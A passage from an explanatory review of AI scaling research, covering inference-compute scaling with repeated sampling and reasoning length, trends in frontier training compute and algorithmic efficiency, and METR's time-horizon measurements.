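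The best method depends partly on whether one counts tokens or time. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. For the same number of tokens, one long chain of reasoning was more accurate than a vote among several answers. But the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster, because the chips generate the answers in parallel.

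### Training against search in Hex

Jones's Hex experiment included an early measurement of this kind. AlphaZero searches a tree of possible positions before each move, and Jones trained every model with trees of 64 positions. Jones separately tested the trained models with trees of 1 to 512 positions, and their Elo ratings rose along an S-shaped curve as the trees grew.

On the 9×9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in inference compute at the same playing strength. Jones had expected inference compute to be much cheaper than training compute and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. Jones suggests that this is because training has to improve play across all positions, while search only has to find a good move in one.

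*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later used an equation developed for training curves to extrapolate Jones's results over inference compute, and the predictions were accurate. In this game, the same form of equation therefore described scaling with both training and inference compute.

### Repeated sampling

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, extended such measurements to language models. They sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. On the mathematics problems in MATH, a model with only 160 million parameters went from 0.27 percent with one attempt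 to 57 percent with 10,000.

For most models and tasks, this equation fitted the coverage c after k attempts:

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Both a and b are negative, so as the number of attempts grows, coverage rises towards 100 percent and its negative logarithm falls as a power law. Brown and colleagues consider the fit less exact than those of training laws, and the fit was poor for one model that wrote formal proofs. More attempts also didn't help one model family, which solved no problems in a set of programming contests.

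### Why a benchmark follows a power law

For a single problem, simple probability predicts a different curve. Suppose a model solves the problem with probability p on each independent attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.01 probability of success, that chance is 37 percent after 100 attempts and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

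Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how many such exponential curves can average out to a power law. A benchmark contains problems with different values of p. If f(p) describes how common each value is, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

with p running from 0 to 1. When k is large, only problems with a very small p still contribute, and for them (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero f(p) is close to C × p^(β − 1), where C and β are positive constants. Replacing kp with u then gives

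U(k) ≈ C × k^(−β) × ∫ u^(β − 1) e^(−u) du

The remaining integral does not depend on k, so the unsolved share falls as k^(−β). The chance that any given problem remains unsolved falls exponentially with k, but the problems still unsolved are increasingly hard, so the average falls only as a power law. When coverage is high, the unsolved share is almost equal to the negative logarithm of coverage, so this is Brown's equation with b = −β. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, if a benchmark follows a power law, its problems must be distributed in this way near p = 0.

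Three invented benchmarks illustrate the effect. On each of them, the model solves half the problems on average with one attempt.

| Attempts | Unsolved if p is 0.5 for every problem | Unsolved if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Unsolved if more problems have p near 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

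The unsolved share falls roughly as 1/k in the third column and as 1/√k in the fourth, which uses a Beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5. A forecaster who knew only the single-attempt score could not tell these benchmarks apart.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on Brown's data for 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, and the success rates near zero were distributed as the explanation requires. They also suggest estimating that distribution and calculating the exponent from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a line to coverage.

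This exponent therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark. Adding a few hundred nearly impossible problems to the benchmark would change the exponent even if the model stayed the same.

Brown and colleagues did find one pattern across models from the same family. The models' coverage curves, plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, had similar shapes and differed mainly in horizontal position. A possible reason is that, in the formula, coverage depends only on the product of k and p when p is small. A better model that multiplies every small p by the same factor therefore shifts the curve sideways without changing the exponent.

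Reinforcement learning can break this pattern. If it raises the pass rate but lowers coverage at many attempts, the curves from before and after training cross. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after training on mathematics, and the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. If training suppresses the only strategy that works on a problem, p drops towards zero. But coverage at 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent on BoxNet, the planning task that Qwen had rarely solved. A sampling curve measured before reinforcement learning is therefore a poor predictor of the curve afterwards.

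### Picking the right answer

Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, counts as performance only if something can recognise a correct answer. Software tests and proof checkers can often do this, but most mathematics problems with a written answer have no such checker. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts Llama-3-8B-Instruct made at each MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. Accuracy rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent at best when a vote or a learned scoring model chose the final answer.

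The gains from voting level off because more samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often, and if that answer is wrong, more votes will not correct it. Using a scoring model to choose an answer can make performance worse at large budgets, since a bigger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores well. Hariri and colleagues therefore define an inference scaling curve in a way that allows performance to fall as the budget grows.

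### When inference compute replaces model size

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared giving a model more compute at inference with using a larger model. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 questions from the MATH benchmark, and sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

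The best method depended on the difficulty of the question. Beam search helped on fairly hard questions, but on easy ones it did worse as the compute budget grew, apparently because it found answers that exploited flaws in the scoring model. Easy questions gained most when a specially trained model revised its answer repeatedly. About 38 percent of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so the system had to choose among all the versions. Matching the method to the difficulty gave the same accuracy as plain sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute.

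For the comparison with a larger model, the two sides must use the same total compute. A model that is M times larger and trained on the same text costs M times more in both pretraining and inference. With 6 operations per parameter and token for training and 2 for inference, the smaller model can match that total by multiplying its inference compute by

M + 3 × (M − 1) × D_pre/D_inf

where D_pre is the number of pretraining tokens and D_inf the number of tokens the model is expected to generate in use. Snell and colleagues took M to be about 14. A model that generates 0.16 tokens in use for every pretraining token can then spend about 258 times more on each answer. At 22 tokens in use for every pretraining token, it can spend only about 16 times more.

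When use was light, the smaller model with extra inference generally won on easy and medium questions. The larger model won on hard questions, and often won when use was heavy. No inference method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller model, because the larger one had no extra inference compute and the budget doesn't count the 2,048 attempts needed to judge difficulty.

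Brown and colleagues also found that the better model size depended on the task. With equal inference compute, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model was almost always better on programming contest problems.

### The o1 curves

In September 2024, OpenAI published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against compute for reinforcement learning and one against compute for reasoning at inference. In both, the accuracy of single answers rose steadily as compute increased on a logarithmic scale. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the second graph as showing the same gain in accuracy each time compute is multiplied by the same factor.

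Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that a straight line of accuracy against the logarithm of compute looks better than it is. If each step to the right means ten times more compute, each equal gain in accuracy takes ten times as much compute as the last. The line must also flatten before accuracy reaches 100 percent, like the sigmoid law for reinforcement learning.

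OpenAI also combined long reasoning with sampling. On AIME, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one answer each, 83 percent with a vote among 64 answers, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. On GPQA, a test of expert knowledge in biology, chemistry and physics, the vote among 64 raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### When longer reasoning does not help

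In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. When the team asked for longer reasoning, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent, while OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable.

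The team also let models choose how long to reason and ranked five answers to each question by length. With five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for short answers to 30 percent for long ones. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because a model that is already failing to solve a question may write more. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

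Two studies from autumn 2026 found problems on tasks that were not designed as traps. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured overthinking in six open reasoning models and found that it lowered accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points on GPQA and less than 2 on MATH. *TuringSpace* (2026) ran four leading models on 125 interactive visual puzzles at every available level of reasoning effort, and more effort helped only some of the models. In a wider comparison of ten models, total reasoning did not explain which were stronger. The stronger models concentrated their reasoning on the hardest puzzles, while the weaker ones reasoned almost as long on easy puzzles.

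According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues proposed that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. They also found that the best length is shorter for more capable models, so the best length measured on one model may be wrong for its successor.

Laber and colleagues measured how success depends on problem size, using tasks such as adding a list of numbers. They tested five open DeepSeek models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the list grew. The characteristic length of this decay increased from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest, roughly as the 0.69 power of model size. But the larger models did not use fewer tokens for a correct answer, and each of their tokens takes more compute. The exponent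 itself may not generalise, because the tasks were simple and the models all came from one family.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the scaling exponent for inference compute depends on the task, the checker and the method. Extra compute helps most when the model is competent but does not yet solve most of the problems. The formula for repeated sampling gives the same result. Going from one attempt to ten raises a success rate of 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent, one of 10 percent to 65 percent, and one of 95 percent to almost 100 percent.

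### Gains beyond the compute used in training

Even where more reasoning improves performance, the gains may stop at the longest reasoning the model practised in training. Tillman uses the term "compute extrapolation" for gains from using more compute per task than in training. For example, if a model's reasoning never exceeded 100,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, its performance at inference improves only up to 100,000 tokens unless there is compute extrapolation, in which case using a million tokens improves it further.

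One exceptionally long training task should not change this classification, so Tillman chooses the boundary, N, such that 99 percent of all training compute goes to tasks that each use at most N. Tillman then describes performance beyond N with a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement ends, and the slope is the actual gain divided by the gain the earlier curve predicts. Suppose a model scores 50 percent at N and the earlier curve predicts 60 percent at ten times N. If the model reaches 55 percent, the slope there is 0.5.

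Tillman thinks that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 gained little or nothing beyond N, and that laboratories have learned to go further only within about the last year, perhaps only in some fields. Mathematics and computer security are likely candidates because a model can more easily recognise partial progress there. Outsiders can't easily test this because they don't know how much compute individual training tasks used.

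There are older, narrower examples of models improving with larger inference budgets than they had in training. Jones's models trained with trees of 64 positions and played better with larger ones. The revision model of Snell and colleagues saw at most four earlier answers in training, yet its accuracy kept improving gradually over longer chains of revisions. The system showed it only the latest four answers at a time. Tillman claims that general language models can now do something similar with long reasoning, at budgets that may be many times higher than in training.

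The distinction determines how far a forecaster can extend a measured curve. A straight line from below N may end abruptly at N in one model and continue for several more powers of ten in the next, even though its early part is the same in both. A test that stops near N would not show the difference.

### What a forecast now has to specify

A model's score on a test now depends on how much compute it uses at inference. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, but would have scored 156 if those submissions had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. Plots of score against inference compute should therefore include the method used to choose answers.

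*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that models trained with more compute score higher at every level of inference compute. Making up for a 10-fold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute, compared with 15 times in Hex. At MIRI's rate, a thousandfold difference in inference compute has about the same effect as a 140-fold difference in training compute, as long as extra inference still helps. A rule that links capability to training compute alone can be wrong by that much.

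According to MIRI, larger models gain more per inference token on hard, long tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones. Newer models perform better at a given token budget and can use larger budgets, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend over time. A forecaster would therefore have to measure again, for each generation, how well models perform at a given budget and how large a budget they can use.

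Compute spent at inference also affects the compute-optimal rule for pretraining, because that rule ignores the compute needed to run the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes the compute used for repeated sampling, which grows with both model size and the number of samples. With that included, a smaller model trained on far more text than the usual rule recommends can be the better choice, because each sample takes less compute. MIRI observes that developers build such models.

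High inference spending on a task may reflect the task's length rather than diminishing returns. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a task twice as long costs about twice as much when people do it. It predicts that models' compute use will likewise grow in proportion to task length on shorter tasks, and faster than that only near the limit of their ability. More capable models would extend the proportional range to longer tasks. To tell the two cases apart, a forecaster has to divide the inference cost by the time a person would need for the same task. If that ratio has stayed the same, costs rose because the tasks got longer.

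## Trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Using a scaling law to forecast a particular year requires estimating how much compute the largest training runs will use by then and how much better methods will reduce the compute needed for a given result. Experiments can't settle either question, so researchers fit trends over time to data on released models. The trend in training compute has kept roughly the same slope since 2020, but it omits much of the compute that developers now use. Estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency vary far more, from about 3-fold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

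### Training compute from 2010 to 2024

Epoch AI maintains a database of models and estimates their training compute when enough information is public. In 2024, it fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute against release date for several groups of models. These included notable models, which are highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used, and frontier models, which were among the ten with the most training compute when they were released.

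| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold |
| Frontier, after a slowdown | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold |
| Ten largest language models, after a slowdown | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold |

The growth rate of training compute for notable models matches the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI had found two years earlier from a third as many estimates. Curves with a bend, a jump or steady acceleration did not fit the data reliably better than a straight line on a log scale, so the trend for notable models held across the change to transformers.

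Growth in frontier training compute slowed at some point between late 2016 and mid-2019. The transformer appeared in that period, but Epoch AI does not link the slowdown to it. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs above about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

The largest language models at first used far less training compute than the largest AI models overall, but they caught up around the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020. If their training compute had kept growing 9.5-fold a year after GPT-3, the largest model in December 2023 would have used about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a seventeenth as much.

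Extrapolating from GPT-3 at four- to fivefold growth a year gives 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the estimate. But these rates come partly from models released after GPT-3, so this isn't a true forecast. Data from before GPT-3's release give annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier ones. Someone using those rates in 2020 would have predicted between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the estimate but spans a factor of 15.

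### Training compute after 2024

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. This fits its other estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year. The largest run in an earlier Epoch AI summary is Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and released in July 2025. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest run therefore grew about 4.3-fold a year.

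A growth rate averaged over six years can hide a recent change. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training, the stages after pretraining, with a smaller model. In February 2026, Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, noted that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. A line fitted to five years of fivefold growth and one year of no growth would still show about 4.4-fold growth a year, which is within Epoch AI's confidence interval of four to six for the headline rate.

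The series also no longer measures quite the same thing. Ho's review finds too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend, so a model's total may omit some of its reinforcement learning. Even with full data, it would be unclear what to count. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI left out two outliers, the game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, partly because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Including them lowers the estimate of frontier growth after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Developers of reasoning models now use compute in a similar way, to generate attempts at problems, so the decision whether to count it affects the main series.

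Experiments and inference were never part of the series. Broader measures include them but do not separate them from final training runs:

- OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.
- Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.
- The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

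Fivefold annual growth in the compute used for the largest training runs is hard to sustain when chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year. Developers have made up part of the difference by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would drop to about 3.6-fold a year. Even that rate would require the largest runs to use a growing share of the world's chips, unless developers used each chip more efficiently.

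### Efficiency estimated from published losses

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues behind the 22,000-fold figure, starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and lets each parameter and each token become more effective over time. In its preferred version, which has no floor, the loss of a model from year Y is

L = A/(N × e^(g(Y − Y0)))^a + B/(D × e^(h(Y − Y0)))^b

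Y0 is a reference year, and g and h are the yearly rates at which methods improve the use of parameters (N) and data (D), respectively. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a given loss falls at a yearly rate of g + h and halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" compiled 231 models with published results on standard text collections, using at most three from any one paper. It compared about 90 versions of an equation for predicting a model's loss, testing each version on models left out of the fit one at a time. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times per year.

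The 22,000-fold figure comes from applying a rate of about this size to the years 2014 to 2023. The study calls this a naive extrapolation, and its data show no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Small differences in the rate compound over nine years. A halving time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold, and the ends of the confidence interval give 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

The regression is also a weak test of whether the efficiency trend survived the move to transformers. Splitting the data at different years showed slightly faster progress after each split, but the difference was pronounced only at the start of 2017. With the transformers removed, the central estimate was 8.8 months, but the confidence interval was too wide to establish that there was any progress. The preferred equation assumes that the exponents a and b never change. Versions with changing exponents predicted the held-out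 models about as well, so the data cannot be used to tell whether progress came from a steady stream of improvements or from one architecture with a steeper slope.

### Bias from developers' choices

The regression treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the result because developers see how good their methods are before deciding how much to scale up.

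To isolate the problem, Whitfill keeps only the data term of the equation and takes logarithms:

ln L = ln B − b ln D − b × h × (Y − Y0) − b × ε

The last term contains ε, the amount by which a developer's methods are better than is normal for that year, and the regression has no data on it. If developers with good methods use less data because they can already win with a modest amount, larger datasets will tend to go with worse methods, and extra data will appear to help less than it does. The regression will then underestimate b and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which makes progress look too fast. If the best developers also have the largest datasets, the regression will overestimate b and make progress look too slow.

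Whitfill considers both cases plausible. In simulations with true progress of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 93 percent when the correlation between hidden quality and the logarithm of dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5 percent when it was +0.5. The size of the error depends heavily on how much hidden quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

A comparison with controlled experiments suggests that the regression overstates progress. The experiments put the exponent b at about 0.37, while the regression gives about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by b, an estimate nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If this error applied to the whole rate, the halving time would be six years, not eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and does not offer a corrected rate.

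The ninefold factor is probably too high. The experimental value comes from an equation with a floor of about 1.8. The regression's preferred equation has no floor, which by itself makes exponents much smaller. Ho and colleagues tried adding a floor and found that the halving time hardly changed. So the small exponent alone is not good evidence of bias, though the bias could still be large.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models from 2022 to 2025 with separate terms for developer and release date, and found that developers clearly differ in efficiency. At the frontier, however, training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. The developer terms control for an advantage that stays constant across a developer's models, but not for one that changes from model to model.

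### Estimates for reasoning models

The 2024 regression covers only pretraining. In August 2025, Ho and Arden Berg estimated the one-time gain from the change to reasoning models. Early reasoning models did about as well on tests such as GPQA and MATH as models without reasoning training would have done with roughly ten times the compute. Ho and Berg compare this to the gain from the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

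MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier capability falls. For each score on an index of benchmark results, it finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them, then fits a line through them by date. The median slope is a 16-fold fall per year and a weighted average is about 60-fold, so the compute needed halves every two to three months. The post forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

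The method depends on a few models at each score. Ho's review notes that at one score, the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 and Grok 4 show how this can happen. They performed similarly, but GPT-5 came out about a month later and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. Nobody's methods improved that much, and the gap arose because the two companies started from different levels of efficiency, which is the variation Whitfill describes.

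Other estimates in Ho's review range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with wide intervals. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

### The role of better data

If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, since the two models have much in common. Two other explanations Ho considers are that some methods gain more at larger scale and that training data improved.

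For the second explanation, Ho draws on an argument by Beren Millidge. Developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well, and they spend billions of dollars on data. They can also distil a model by training it on a stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. Part of that apparent gain comes from leaving out the compute used to train the teacher.

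Better data probably doesn't explain all of the gains in algorithmic efficiency. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find rapid progress. Data improvements may also depend on scale. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds that filtering helps at small amounts of compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. The 2024 regression cannot separate data quality from better use of the same data, so its estimated rate of progress includes both.

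### Why the rates do not form one line

| Estimate | Measure of performance | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on standard texts, up to 2023 | Pretraining compute for a given loss | About 3-fold a year |
| Ho and Berg | Tests such as GPQA and MATH | One-time gain from early reasoning models | About 10-fold |
| MIRI | Index of benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | Lowest training compute that reaches a given score | 16- to 60-fold a year |

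A plot joining the first and last rows would show progress speeding up sharply in 2023. Some of that speedup may be real, but switching to a different measure of performance would produce a jump even if the pace of progress had not changed. For example, training data that resembles benchmark questions can raise a benchmark score without lowering the loss on Wikipedia articles much.

None of the estimates counts the compute a reasoning model uses to answer. By MIRI's estimate from the previous section, a model can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute with about 25 times more inference compute. A comparison of training compute alone would show this as a tenfold gain in efficiency, even though part of the cost has shifted to the user.

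Catching up also differs from advancing the frontier. A developer trying to match last year's best model can distil it, but distillation alone does not produce a model better than any existing teacher. A 60-fold fall in the cost of an old capability therefore does not mean that the leading developer's compute has become 60 times more effective. Multiplying MIRI's yearly rate by Ho and Berg's tenfold step would also count part of that step twice, because the yearly rate already includes later models that reach their scores partly through reasoning.

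*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first comes from the 2024 regression and the second from a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third comes from the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because the price of running a model can fall without any change in the compute needed to train it.

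### Comparing methods at old or new compute

The measured gain from a scale-dependent method also depends on the compute used to test it. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports tests by a University of Chicago team on a model with about 165 million parameters. Three methods known to help at small scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain, while multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave almost no gain in training. Josephson estimates that methods needing large amounts of compute account for perhaps 99 percent of historical gains. But the tests used only one model size, so this estimate is based mainly on the team's reading of earlier papers.

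Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works out how much this could distort a forecast. The forecast is for a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and improve software in a rapid feedback loop while the amount of hardware hardly grows. In many models of this scenario, the outcome depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and dies out if r is below 1.

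All the numbers in Davidson's example are invented. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one, using new methods, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. There are two ways to calculate the gain:

- At new compute, the company asks how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3-fold.
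- At old compute, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain is 2.5-fold.

The second figure is the right one for a scenario with fixed hardware, because training runs would not get larger after a new method is discovered. Using it instead of the first figure lowers the logarithmic growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter.

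Davidson still expects the distortion to be small, guessing that companies compare their methods every few months. With one comparison a year, the gain in the example is 33 percent higher at new compute than at old. With a comparison every four months, compute would grow only 1.44-fold between comparisons, and the overstatement would be about 10 percent if the new methods arrived evenly over the year. An estimate that credits the transformer with nearly a decade of later growth in compute is much more distorted. Davidson asks companies to publish both calculations because outsiders cannot check how often the companies compare methods.

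In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts yields a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25, so the gain grows 29 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. The joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues gives 8 or 9 percent. For the move from LSTMs to transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain grew 2.4-fold per tenfold increase. How much the choice of compute level matters therefore depends on which methods a company adopted between the two models.

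### What past rates imply about future ones

Forethought uses the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 2025, to estimate how much past progress in algorithmic efficiency depended on growth in compute. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so progress at fixed compute would be even slower without another change of that size.

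Gundlach and colleagues concluded that algorithmic progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Forethought accepts this as one possible reading but argues that scale dependence also makes past progress a worse guide to future progress. If each new level of compute makes a new set of methods worthwhile, the number of good methods available at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence of how many there are at 10^27 or 10^32. Progress at fixed compute could then be faster at those levels than it was at 10^18. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning for reasoning probably also grow with scale, but no experiment has measured its compute-equivalent gain across a wide range of compute.

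The choice of rate affects how long a cap on training compute would limit capabilities. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, in about two years a run at the cap would match what now takes 10^25 FLOP. With a 13-month doubling time this would take about three and a half years, and at MIRI's catch-up rates only seven to ten months. The catch-up rates are probably too fast for this case, because they include distillation from stronger models, and the cap would prevent developers from training new ones.

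## Trends in the measured capability of released models

A forecaster can also extend the trend in past test results without considering compute or efficiency. On the two best-known measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), progress became faster but stayed regular after reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

### Computing a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR typically gets about four attempts per task. For 29 percent of the 228 tasks in the suite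 they analysed, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

An AI model then attempts each task six times, with tools and within a limit on tokens and time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR fits this curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a human time t. A better model generally has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time task length doubles. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log2(t) equals α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β).

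Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.6 and the horizon is two hours. The curve then gives the model a 65 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23 percent chance of completing an eight-hour one. The chance reaches 80 percent for tasks of about 24 minutes. METR also publishes this 80 percent horizon, and its trend is very similar. If the fit uses the same β for every model, the two horizons always differ by the same factor, so they double at the same rate.

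A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people with little prior context, like new hires, so an employee who already knows the code might need much less time.

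Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit does not use release dates. The exponential growth of time horizons in the results is therefore not built into the method.

### Three versions of METR's trend

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR was fairly confident only that the horizon doubled between one and four times a year. In the accompanying paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al. (2025) noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

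METR revised its tasks in January 2026. It removed 15, added 73 and updated 53. This increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results, from a new version of the suite that includes more open-ended and far longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

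| Version of the suite | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
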